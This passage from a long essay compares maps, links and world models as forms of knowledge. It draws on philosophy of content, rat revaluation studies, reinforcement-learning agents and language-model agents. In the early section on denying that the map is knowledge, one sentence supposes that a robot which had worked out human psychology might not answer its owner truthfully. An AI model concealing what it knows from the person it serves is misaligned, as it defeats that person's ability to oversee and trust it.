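This version gives roughly the expected result in all three cases. An ordinary reader can use a map or a textbook almost at once. The comment's equivalent of the data recorder is a disk with 10,000 hours of video taken from ships, which would take more than three years to watch at eight hours a day. The helmsman would have to extract the shape of the coast from the video before steering by it, so the disk contains knowledge to a lesser degree. The drawback is that whether an object contains knowledge now depends on who is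 alive. When the last person who can read a language dies, the textbooks written in it stop containing knowledge, and they contain it again if someone later deciphers them.

### Denying that the map is knowledge

One could also accept that the sunken map was not knowledge. The crew knew the coast because they could have steered by what they had learned, and that knowledge ended when they drowned. The map was only something others might have learned the coast from. On this view, we hesitate to deny that the map was knowledge because we imagine going aboard and reading it, which would give us knowledge.

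This view's conclusions about the map and the textbook conflict with the way most people talk, but it is more plausible than it first appears. We can usually restate claims about the knowledge in a textbook as claims about what its readers would learn, so people can still say what they want to say about books.

It is much harder to deny that an agent can have knowledge it hasn't used. If knowledge had to be used to count as knowledge, Flint's robot vacuum cleaner would know nothing about human psychology until it acted on what it had worked out, and its owner would want to discover what it had worked out before then. Flint adds that the owner may not be able to rely on asking the robot, since it might not answer truthfully. Anyone who denies that the map is knowledge should therefore still accept that an agent knows whatever it could act on.

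### Meaning as the result of optimisation

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski asks instead what makes the map a map of that coast. In the essay *Teleosemantics!*, Demski answers that a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately. The crew kept correcting the map to fit the coast, so the map is about the coast. This remains true whatever happens to the map afterwards, even if nobody uses it.

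This view still holds that a map corresponds to the world, but explains the map's meaning by the purpose of the correspondence. Correspondence is symmetrical, so the coast carries as much information about the map as the map does about the coast, yet the coast is not about the map. Demski's explanation is that one could improve the fit by changing either, but the crew changed only the map. In practice, changing the map and changing the world can be hard to separate. Flint points out in a comment that once people adopt a way of classifying things, they change the world in ways that suggest the same classification to others.

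Demski also wants to avoid a regress. If a map gets its meaning from the beliefs of its readers, and their beliefs are maps too, something inside their heads would have to read those maps, and so on. An optimisation process can give a belief its meaning without reading it.

Demski's view also allows for error. A blindfolded person who is in Paris but believes they are in London may have a detailed picture of their surroundings that is entirely wrong. For Demski, the picture is still about their surroundings if that is what their mind has been trying to get right. On a theory that says a picture is about whatever it fits best, it may be hard to explain what this one is a picture of.

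Philosophers have developed related theories for decades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most of them rely on biological functions, which depend on what natural selection or learning favoured in the past. Fred Dretske, for example, first held that a state indicates a fact only if the fact is certain given that state. A state then cannot indicate anything false, just as it cannot carry false information under Kaelbling and Rosenschein's definition. To allow for error, Dretske said that a representation has the function of indicating something, since a thing can fail to perform its function.

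Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander disagree about how much a signal's meaning depends on its use. When a frog sees a fly and snaps at it, Millikan's theory emphasises what the frog uses its visual signal for, so the signal means "frog food". Neander's theory emphasises what the visual system evolved to respond to, so the signal means something like "small, dark and moving". But even on Millikan's theory, a frog doesn't have to act on a signal for it to have meaning. The signal's function comes from the history of signals like it, so a frog that sees a fly and ignores it can still represent the fly.

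Knowledge requires more than meaning, because a false map also means something. The natural extension is that an object contains knowledge if it accurately reflects what some process optimised it to reflect, and does so because of that process. By this definition, the sunken map and the textbook contain knowledge, and a rock contains none. The recorder contains knowledge of its sensor readings, because engineers designed it to store them faithfully, but not of the shape of the course or the coast, which nobody optimised it to reflect.

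### Swampman

The sunken map has the right history, but nobody uses it. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson described a thought experiment with the reverse case. Colliding particles happen to form an exact physical replica of Davidson in a swamp. The replica, called Swampman, talks as Davidson would, and even close friends can't tell them apart. But nothing in Swampman's brain has any history of selection or learning, so on most teleosemantic theories its thoughts are about nothing. Many people find this conclusion very hard to accept.

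The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to dismiss the example. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is false. Water without H₂O was never possible, though it would have been natural in 1700 to think it was. David Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a theory about thoughts in the actual world, so it doesn't matter what thoughts a merely possible creature would have. In *What Really Lives in the Swamp?*, Richmond argues against Millikan that even outlandish thought experiments can shed light on science if we treat them as illustrations of scientific reasoning.

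Demski responds in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* by distinguishing two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if an optimisation process actually produced it. It is structurally optimised if we can predict it well by assuming that it serves some purpose, as we can predict a chess grandmaster's moves by assuming that the grandmaster wants to win. Swampman's thoughts are structurally optimised from the start, so they have meaning in this sense. They may soon have meaning in the historical sense too, because Swampman's brain starts to correct them as soon as he looks around.

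In the structural sense, even accidental patterns can mean something. Among all the gas in the universe, some particles will at some moment happen to spell "1+1=2", and a whole textbook could in principle form in space dust. Demski doubts that we can rule out these cases by saying that we predict gas better if we assume it moves at random, because we have to be able to consider the one patch of gas by itself, at the moment when it spells the sum. The historical sense excludes such accidents, but it also excludes Swampman, at least at first. Demski treats the choice between the two senses as open.

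James Diacoumis, whose objection prompted Demski's essay, proposes a definition of meaning that includes Swampman's states but excludes the dust's. On this proposal, a state has meaning if one mechanism produces it and another uses it, as a frog's visual system produces signals that its tongue muscles use. Swampman has both mechanisms and the dust has neither. But this brings use back into the definition, so the sunken map is a problem again, because the only people who could have used it drowned with the crew that produced it. The map has meaning only if we count navigators in general as its users.

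### Sailing directions

The replies differ as follows on whether the three objects contain knowledge:

| What knowledge requires | Sunken map | Raw data recorder | Unread textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| actual use | no | no | no |
| an agent that could act on it | partial, for someone who could fetch it | partial, for someone who could process it | partial, for someone who could open it |
| any possible reader | yes | yes | yes |
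| an ordinary reader | yes | a little | yes |
| optimisation for accuracy | yes | only of its sensor readings | yes |

The last two replies come closest to the usual judgements about what counts as knowledge, but they lead to different answers in other cases. A textbook that formed by chance in space dust could have readers but has no history of optimisation, while a textbook in a lost language has that history but no readers.

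None of this favours world models over links. Suppose the crew had written a book of sailing directions instead of drawing a map. One entry might be: "To enter the harbour in a west wind, keep the church tower in line with the mill, which takes you clear of the reef." This is a link with a goal, a condition, an action and a consequence. If the book had gone down with the ship, it would be just as natural to say the book contained knowledge.

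The sunken map therefore counts against the view that knowledge must actually be used, but the link account doesn't have to hold that view, because an agent can have a link it never needs. The account does claim that information with no path to action isn't knowledge. If the path has to lie within a single agent, neither the map nor the sailing directions count as knowledge, but if it can run through a reader, both do, because a navigator can work out a course from either.

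## What each kind of knowledge can do when the goal or the world changes

In a situation it has practised, an agent may act the same way whether it has stored responses, links that include consequences, or a full world model. The difference matters when the goal or the world changes. Psychologists use revaluation tests to tell these kinds of knowledge apart. They change the value of an outcome, or the route to it, and check whether behaviour adjusts without new practice.

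### Two changes for the locked-lab robot

Suppose the robot has only its 12-entry policy for the lab, and we give it the new goal of being in the store with the key. Starting in the hall, it goes to the store and takes the key, which achieves the goal in two actions. It then goes back to the hall, because that is the policy's next action. Only two of the 12 entries suit the new goal, so the robot has to relearn the other ten.

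A robot with the 60-entry transition table has nothing to relearn. It finds the two-action route after looking up at most ten entries.

Whether links work for a new goal depends on how general their conditions are. Suppose the robot has kept the links it worked out by chaining backward from the lab, along with their consequences. One link leads to the store and another to having the key, so it can combine them for the new goal. But the robot only went to the store to fetch the key, so the first link's condition is "in the hall, key not held". If the robot is in the hall and already has the key, none of its links leads to the store, though it could walk there. Links this narrow fail from five of the 12 states, whereas the STRIPS statements, which require only that the robot be in the hall, work from all 12.

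Now suppose the goal is the lab again, but the door no longer locks. If the robot can see that the door is unlocked, this is hardly a test, because even the policy has an entry for an unlocked door. In a harder version, the bolt still slides out and the robot's sensor still reads "locked", but the frame has worn away and the door opens anyway. The table shows what each robot has to correct:

| Stored form | New goal | Worn door frame |
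|---|---|---|
| Lab policy | 10 of 12 entries | 3 of 12 entries |
| Links with general conditions | nothing | 1 condition |
| Transition table | nothing | 2 of 60 entries |

None of the robots can discover the worn frame by thinking, so each keeps fetching the key until it happens to try the door without it, just as two of Sutton's Dyna agents never found the new shortcut in their maze. After one successful try, a robot with the table can also work out that in the store it should leave the key and go back to the hall. A robot with only a policy may learn to walk in from the hall, but in the store it will keep taking the key until it has practised from there. Links do best here because dropping one condition corrects the robot's expectations both with and without the key, while the table has a separate entry for each case.

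### Food on the eleventh day

In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze, one trial a day. The first group always found food at the end, and the second never did. The third found no food until day 11, according to UCF's *Psych in Real Life*. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, after a single reward, these rats did as well as the first group.

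Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rats had learned something that didn't show until they had a use for it. Latent learning is hard to explain if rats store only responses that reward has strengthened. A single reward should then teach them little more than the last step, as it did for Sutton's trial-and-error agent.

The experiment doesn't show that the rats had a map, because a rat could do as well with a separate link for each junction, recording where each turn leads. It could also use a successor representation, which stores how often the rat can expect to visit each place, and combine that with what it has learned about the food.

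### Making the food worthless

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), by Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson, reports experiments that lowered an outcome's value instead of raising it. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. The researchers then used injections that caused illness to put some of the rats off that food. Finally, they gave the rats the lever again but no food, so the rats could not learn anything new from the results of pressing. The rats that had gone off the food pressed less than the others.

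Drummond and Niv (2024) compare two theories of what a rat learns when it presses for food. On Edward Thorndike's theory, reward strengthens a connection between a situation and a response, but the animal stores nothing about the reward itself, so a rat should keep pressing for food it no longer wants. On Tolman's theory, the rat connects the action with its outcome, so it should press less if the outcome loses its value or if pressing stops producing it. The rats' behaviour fits Tolman's theory, but a single link from pressing to food would be enough to explain it. Devaluation tests can therefore distinguish habits from links that include consequences, but they tell us little about whether a rat has a wider model of its world.

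The result also depends on training. Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), summarise the later experiments:

- After moderate training, rats press less for a food that has lost its value. After extensive training with one lever and one food, they keep pressing.
- If the rats can choose between two actions that produce two different foods, they stay sensitive to a food's value even after extensive training.
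- Extensively trained rats also seem to stay sensitive in the action closest to the reward, going to the tray where the food arrives, though the evidence for this is weaker.
- Damage to one brain region, the dorsolateral striatum, prevents the habit from forming. Damage to another, the prelimbic cortex, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive.

When researchers disabled a third region, the infralimbic cortex, in rats that had already formed the habit, the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. They must therefore have still known what pressing produced while the habit controlled their behaviour. So an agent that fails a revaluation test may have the relevant knowledge but not be using it.

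### Changing the reward or the route

Ida Momennejad and colleagues designed a test that can distinguish a successor representation from a full model. In their first experiment, 58 people watched pictures appear in two fixed sequences of three, each ending in a different reward, and learned which opening picture led to the larger reward. The researchers then showed only the later pictures. In some games they swapped the two rewards, and in others they made each middle picture lead to the other sequence's ending. Either change reversed which opening picture was better, but the participants didn't see the opening pictures again until the researchers asked which one they preferred.

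| What a person has stored | Rewards swapped | Routes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each opening picture | no adjustment | no adjustment |
| Successor representation | full adjustment | no adjustment |
| What follows each picture | full adjustment | full adjustment |

People's preferences shifted when either the rewards or the routes changed, but they shifted more when the rewards changed. People also took longer to answer after the routes changed. In a second experiment, 88 people chose their way through the rooms of a castle. The odds that they would switch their first choice after a route change were a little under half the odds after a reward change.

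One possible explanation is that people plan with a full model but learn about routes more slowly than about rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate three times as high for rewards as for transitions.

Momennejad and colleagues tested this with a version of the castle game in which the routes stayed the same but a large new reward made a different second move best. A planner that is slow only at learning routes should cope well, but a successor representation should fail because it assumes that the agent will make the same second move as before. People found this version about as hard as a change of route. A mixture of a successor representation and a full model fitted the results best, but the researchers note that several kinds of mixture could produce the same pattern. For example, people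 may rehearse the changed routes in memory and update their long-range predictions before they answer.

### New goals for artificial agents

In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) built a version of Tolman's test for neural networks. Each maze contained 20 objects. The agents practised going to 15 of them and passed the other five many times on the way. When those five became the goals, the agents were much worse at reaching them than the practised ones, even though their training had also required them to reproduce everything they saw. A trip to a blue pyramid trains the network to reach the pyramid, but doesn't require it to store the way to a red sphere it passes in a form it could use later.

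The agent performed better when the researchers gave it a record of a relevant earlier trip, but still much worse than it did with practised objects. The researchers chose the record, a step that an agent on its own would have to do itself.

The same gap appeared in a task with codes. The networks could recite a code's definition and could apply it when it was provided. But without it, they could not encode symbols they had never practised in that code. On the link account, the networks had stored the definition but had no path from it to action.

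Brown and Young (2026) found that goals an agent learns early can persist and influence the goals it learns later. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents in more than 100 ways, on one task or several in sequence, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

An agent that plans with a world model should handle new goals more easily. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared such a planner with five model-free methods. All learned from recordings of a dot moving around two rooms joined by a door. Four of the model-free methods learned goal-conditioned policies. The fifth, HILP, learned to arrange states so that the distance between two of them matched the number of steps from one to the other. It also learned a policy for moving through this arrangement in any direction.

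The researchers then gave the dot a new task, escaping from a pursuer. The planner normally chooses actions that minimise the dot's predicted distance from a goal, so they only had to reverse the sign to maximise its predicted distance from the pursuer. HILP could also try the task, by moving in the opposite direction, but it was less successful. The goal-conditioned policies could not attempt it because they accept only places to reach as goals.

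### Models that inherit a goal from their data

Still, a learned model can fail when nothing but the goal has changed. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, trained models on recordings of one task and used them to plan for another. Every position and action in the new task had occurred in training, though often not in the same combination. In Push-T, for example, the agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. In Avoid-T, it only has to move around while keeping clear of the block. These are some of the success rates, in per cent:

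| Model | Push-T | Avoid-T | Insert a peg | Extract a peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 85 | 27 | 27 | 6 |
| DINO-WM | 74 | 11 | 35 | 11 |
| DriftWorld | 43 | 0 | 63 | 19 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 85 | 85 | 70 | 24 |
| Model given exact positions | 93 | 100 | 74 | 17 |

Nam and colleagues suspect that the models partly learn what the recorded agents tended to do. In the recordings for Push-T, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. If π is the recorded agents' policy, a model can fit such data well by learning

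P̂(s′ | s, a) ≈ Σ P(s′ | s, b) π(b | s)

where the sum runs over all actions b. The right-hand side doesn't contain a, so this model ignores the action it is supposed to evaluate. Suppose that in every recording of our robot, it unlocks the door as soon as it is in the hall with the key. A model that always predicts an unlocked door in that situation would make no mistakes on the recordings, but it would be useless for predicting what happens if the robot goes back to the store.

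To look for this shortcut, the researchers kept the state fixed and gave the models different actions. The predictions changed least in situations where the recorded agents had behaved most predictably. The shortcut can't fully explain the failures at Avoid-T, because the last model in the table was trained on the same behaviour and succeeded every time. That model received exact positions instead of images, so the other models' failures must come partly from how they process images. Exact positions were not enough for the peg task, however.

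The Sensorimotor World Model also had to infer from two successive states which action came between them. This forces a model to keep track of what actions change, which may be why this model worked in Avoid-T. But its success rate with the peg still fell by about two-thirds.

These results weaken one of the main arguments for world models. A world model takes no goal as input, but its predictions can still depend on the goals of the agents that produced its data.

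### Altered surroundings

Sobal and colleagues also tested their six methods in mazes. All of them could learn to reach every goal in a fixed maze. When the walls moved, only the planner did well, even after practising in as few as five layouts. The agents could see the new walls, so this test is closer to the example of our robot seeing an unlocked door than to that of the worn frame.

Hidden changes are harder to adapt to. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) examines agents that store long-range predictions, much like a successor representation, in buildings where the doors and walls move between episodes. A single set of predictions for every layout averages over them, so an agent that has found the door on the left in half the buildings and on the right in the rest has accurate predictions for neither layout. The paper proposes that the agent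 infer the layout from its recent experience and use it as a further input to its predictions.

*JEPA-TTT* (2026) keeps the task the same and changes only the transition function. The agent receives no score during the test, which rules out methods that learn from reward, but a world model can still learn by comparing its predictions with what it observes. The paper therefore keeps training the model during the test. A link from a goal to an action could improve in the same way if it included a consequence.

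### The price of flexibility

Planning takes time. To make each 25-step plan, the planner that Nam and colleagues used simulated 9,000 sequences of actions, in 30 rounds of 300. It generated each new round to resemble the best 30 sequences from the previous one. Sobal and colleagues found that their planner ran about 100 times slower than the model-free methods.

In one test in *Fast-JEPA* (2026), the simulated world keeps moving while the agent plans, so a slow planner acts on outdated information. Planning for a version of Push-T took about 775 milliseconds with LeWorldModel and 14 with the paper's own method, so planning speed depends partly on how the system is designed.

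In the two rooms, the planner succeeded almost half the time after only a few thousand recorded steps, better than any rival. But with three million steps of good data, it came last, at 80%, while the others scored between 86% and 100%. The researchers suggest that it gains less from skilful recordings because it learns how the world responds rather than a policy.

They then removed every recording in which the dot went through the door. The planner's success rate fell to 34%, and the goal-conditioned policies' rates fell to between 8% and 26%. The policies' training used only goals taken from the same recording, so it never included reaching the other room. HILP, which has no explicit model to predict the result of each action, still succeeded every time. A well-organised model-free method can therefore sometimes combine separate experiences better than a planner.

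A wrong model can also do more harm than a wrong habit. Errors build up over a long plan, and the search tends to favour plans that look good because of errors. Suppose one of the robot's 60 entries wrongly shows that it can enter the lab directly from the store. The planner will choose this two-action route over the real five-action route, and the robot will walk into a wall every time until it corrects the entry. A robot that had practised its policy in the real building would have no reason to try the false route.

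### Relying on the less uncertain system

If stored values are better in some situations and planning in others, an agent could keep both and choose between them. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain does this by comparing how uncertain each system is. In their model, both systems estimate the probability that an action will eventually lead to reward. Each estimate has a mean and a variance, and the agent uses

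Q(s, a) = the planned mean, if the planned variance is smaller; otherwise the stored mean

It then chooses among actions with probabilities proportional to e^(βQ), and a higher β makes it favour the best action more strongly. The variance measures the agent's ignorance, not the randomness of outcomes, so it is zero if the agent is sure that pressing a lever brings a reward exactly half the time.

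The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. Planning makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about the world immediately affects the value of every action that depends on it. But a real planner has to take shortcuts, and Daw and colleagues assume that each step of search adds some error. Looking up a stored value adds no such error, but a new reward is slow to change the stored values of earlier actions. Neither system's uncertainty ever falls to zero, because both gradually discount old experience in case the world has changed.

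Some made-up variances show how this could explain the results with rats:

| Action and training | Planned | Stored | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the lever, moderate training | 0.025 | 0.040 | planning |
| Pressing the lever, extensive training | 0.016 | 0.013 | stored value |
| Going to the food tray, extensive training | 0.011 | 0.013 | planning |
| Pressing the lever, extensive training, two actions and two foods | 0.018 | 0.020 | planning |

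Going to the tray takes one less step of search than pressing the lever, so planning stays more certain. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less experience of each, which adds more uncertainty to the stored values than to planning. The rats' behaviour followed the same pattern in the researchers' simulations.

The proposal explains a varied set of results qualitatively with one principle, but the explanation depends heavily on the error assumed in each step of search. Without that error, planning would have no disadvantage to offset its better use of experience. The proposal also relies on each system having a good estimate of its own accuracy. After an undetected change, a system's estimate may be high even though its predictions are wrong. For example, if a world model had learned to ignore its action input and its estimated uncertainty was low, the rule would leave it in control.

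Comparing the two variances before every action would also save no time if the agent had to finish planning first. Daw and colleagues suggest that an agent could instead compare them at each step of the search, and keep searching only while the likely improvement is worth the time and energy. Our robot might plan as far as unlocking the door, find that its stored value for the next state was reliable enough, and stop planning.

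## What trained networks and language-model agents turn out to hold

An agent can know more than its behaviour reveals, as a rat can when it presses a lever out of habit. Such knowledge is easier to look for in artificial networks, because researchers can record and change any internal value. The most informative studies examine networks that nobody designed to store either links from goals to actions or a world model.

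### Reading a feature, then changing it

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a feature, such as whether a door is locked, from these activations. For each possible answer k, it computes the score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights, and outputs the answer with the highest score. Researchers fit the weights to recorded examples with known answers. If the probe then does well on new examples, the activations carry information about the feature.

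A successful probe shows only correspondence, which the bare outline on the store's shelf also has. Researchers can go further by adding w_k to the activations, so that the probe would now indicate k, and checking whether the network behaves as if k were true. If our robot ran on a network, and turning on its "door locked" feature made it fetch a key it didn't need, that feature would help guide the robot.

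The best-known early example of both steps involves the board game Othello. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a network trained only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves had formed a representation of the board. When they edited this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes could read the board well if the probes classified each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white.

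### A Sokoban agent that plans

The Othello network predicted moves but had no goal of its own. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) applied the same methods to an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. Each level in their version is an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets.

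The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps and was never trained to predict the effects of its actions. It has three layers, each with 32 memory channels, so each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It updates this memory three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues probed for two features of each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The answer to either can also be "never". Because the answers depend on what the agent goes on to do, a probe can't simply read them off the board. For comparison, the researchers trained other probes on the visible board. The scores below are averages over the five possible answers, calculated from the study's detailed results, and a perfect score is 1:

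| Feature | Squares the probe can see | Agent's memory, best layer | Visible board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's next step | 3 by 3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Next push of a box | 3 by 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The readings usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the grid. Bush and colleagues observed the network extending these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and sometimes replacing a short route that wouldn't work with a longer one that would. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the routes became better predictions of what it did afterward.

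In one test, a box and a target lie at the far end of a corridor, and another target lies in the entrance with a box beside it. If the agent pushes the nearer box onto its target first, it seals the corridor. The agent could solve at least half of these levels without any waiting steps when the corridor was two squares long, but it needed two waiting steps when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was 14. We would expect this if the agent has to search back along the corridor to discover the problem.

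The researchers then tried to change the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either. By default, it chose the short one. They added the weights for "never" to squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. These are the success rates, in per cent, with random weights of similar size for comparison:

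| Layer | Agent's route | Random weights | Box's route | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The plans therefore guide the agent's behaviour. They also became readable at about the stage of training when the agent began to benefit from waiting.

The agent could form plans for levels with five or six boxes, which did not appear in its training. When the researchers blocked a planned route with a new wall, it found another route. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in three of the five examples shown and kept to the old plan in the other two. They suspect that the network treats some routes as finished and stops searching.

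Bush and colleagues describe the agent as searching with an implicit world model, but the features they probed for don't by themselves show that it has one. "If a box is on this square, push it right" contains a condition and an action, and the only goal is to solve the level. It doesn't include the result of the push.

### Moves in the activations, consequences in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found the missing consequences in the weights of a separately trained network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its memory channels by hand and found that 59 hold planned routes. For example, a high value at a square in one of the "right" channels means that a box on that square will go right. When they stopped these 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%.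 Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The weights between channels build the routes. If a "right" channel is active at one square, these weights activate it at the next square to the right, where the push would put the box. Other weights build routes backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. If a box has two routes, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the weights encode how each action changes position, and so contain part of a transition function. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks trained from different random starts.

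This network resembles the mixed forms that planners use. Its temporary activations pair places with moves, as links do, and its permanent weights store some of the effects of those moves, as a world model does. But the weights only extend and erase routes, and nobody has shown that they can fully predict the next board. The network has only ever had one kind of goal, so we also can't tell whether the same weights would help it with another, such as lining the boxes up against a wall.

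The study also shows a weakness of probes. The researchers tried to change the agent's action by altering its plan for its own movements. Changing the channels directly worked 53.2% of the time, but using a probe's weights worked only 20.7% of the time. The probe had also given weight to channels that tended to be active at the same time but had less effect on the agent's choice.

### Accurate predictions without a coherent model

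A network can also predict well without learning the rules that produce its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

The researchers tested whether the model had gone beyond the shapes of orbits, which Kepler described, to Newton's law, which explains them. They trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.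 The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues gave networks small invented tasks, in which each board has a random label of 0 or 1, and studied how the networks generalised. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to games that lead to different boards. Each of these is scored from 0, for an uninformative network, to 1. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 and 0.62 after learning to predict Othello moves, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 without that training. The moves it predicted after training were legal about 90% of the time, but its scores had not risen, so the training had made it no more likely to rely on the board.

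In one study, networks tended to group together boards that have the same legal next moves. When a network was trained to reproduce the whole board, its version often had some squares wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Similarly, the smallest model for our robot's lab goal stops tracking the key once the door is unlocked.

These results are compatible with the earlier Othello work. Probes and edits show that the network contains information about the board and that this information affects the predicted moves, while Vafa and colleagues test whether the network uses it to learn something new. Their tests are strong evidence against a general-purpose model in these networks, but weaker evidence about what agents contain. The orbit network never acts, so its training didn't require it to predict what an action would change. The Sokoban agent had to choose between pushes, and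 its weights contain information about some of the consequences of those pushes.

### Language-model agents that store what to do

A language-model agent combines a language model with a program that calls the model repeatedly and connects it to tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this program a harness. Much of what such an agent learns after training is stored as text, so people can read it. *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (2026) distinguishes stored knowledge of how to accomplish tasks from world models.

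*SynWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "action knowledge" to mean written descriptions of what each tool does and written workflows for breaking a task into steps. The system picks a few tools, invents practice tasks that require them, and has the agent attempt the tasks. A language model then compares the results with the existing text and revises the text. The system explores many rewrites, favoring those that have led to better scores.

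SynWorld was tested on ToolBench, where tasks require several tools, and HotpotQA, where the agent answers questions by using one search tool several times. With the language model GPT-4-turbo, it passed 59.3% of ToolBench tasks and scored 59.9 on HotpotQA. ReAct, a standard method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, scored 50.7% and 54.6. SynWorld beat the best competing method on each benchmark by 2.5 and 1.7 points, respectively.

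Removing the refined tool descriptions lowered the ToolBench pass rate by 6.2 points, while removing the refined workflows lowered it by only 3.0. With another language model, Qwen-long, the drops were 3.4 and 0.2 points. A good tool description covers what a call needs and what it returns, much as a planner's operator does. So even in a system designed around action knowledge, the part that helped most was information a world model would also contain.

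Other systems store complete skills. *SoK* (2026) reports that skills selected by people raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on the SkillsBench benchmark. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) describes a structure that stores which action should follow another in a given state. This structure is close to a set of explicit links.

However, storing whatever worked before can make an agent do worse. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents on 134 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation about finding, cleaning, heating and moving objects. With a smaller version of the language model Qwen, the agent succeeded at 72.4% of the tasks without memories and 20.1% with complete records of earlier successes. With a larger version, its success rate fell from 87.3% to 69.4%. Adapting the memories to the current task raised the rates to 81.3% and 93.3%,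 though the gain over having no memories was statistically significant only for the larger model.

*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in another set of household tasks. Using raw records of success lowered the average score from 45.0 to 36.0, while the full system, which draws lessons from experience and checks them for consistency, scored 58.9. A complete record includes the conditions that mattered but also irrelevant details, like the corridor light in Modelleyen's first explanation of the lock.

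### Language-model agents that predict first

Some agents predict the result of an action before taking it. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a web agent called WMA, whose developers found that ordinary language models couldn't accurately simulate the effects of actions on web pages, so they trained a separate model to do it. Another system, WALL-E, checks whether a proposed action is valid and has the language model plan again if it isn't.

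Even perfect predictions may not help agents. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models that process images and text try out actions in an exact copy of their environment. The tasks were Sokoban, crossing a frozen lake, finding a location and moving objects with a robot arm. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved on average, by one and two percentage points. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell further on every task.

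Agents often got stuck in loops, replanned without making progress, or used the simulation to confirm a wrong idea. GPT-5 improved from 6% to 14% in Sokoban and from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake, and newer models may use a simulator better. But the result is a clear case of agents that had an accurate model and couldn't use it to choose well.

Learned predictions have had mixed results too. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) presents WorldEvolver, which improves its predictions by storing observed outcomes and deriving rules from its mistakes. With a weaker language model, it raised success rates by an average of 2.2 points in ALFWorld and 3.3 in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. With a stronger model, it improved results in two of four comparisons and worsened them in the other two.

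### Both kinds of experience in one agent

The most direct comparison of the two approaches comes from Lu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths*. At each step, their agent proposes up to eight actions and predicts what it would observe after each. It then gives each action a cost, C, from 0 to 100, based on expected progress and risk, and computes a weight:

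w_k = exp(−C_k / λ) / Σ exp(−C_j / λ)

The sum runs over all the proposed actions. With λ = 10, an action with a cost of 10 gets about 20 times the weight of one with a cost of 40. A final call to the language model selects an action, and about four times in five it is one with the highest weight.

The agent can learn from experience in two ways. Planner memory stores lessons from steps that succeeded or failed, and helps the agent propose and choose actions. World-model memory stores observed outcomes and rules, and helps it predict. Lu and colleagues switched each on and off, using the language model Gemma 4. These are the percentages of tasks solved in a single attempt:

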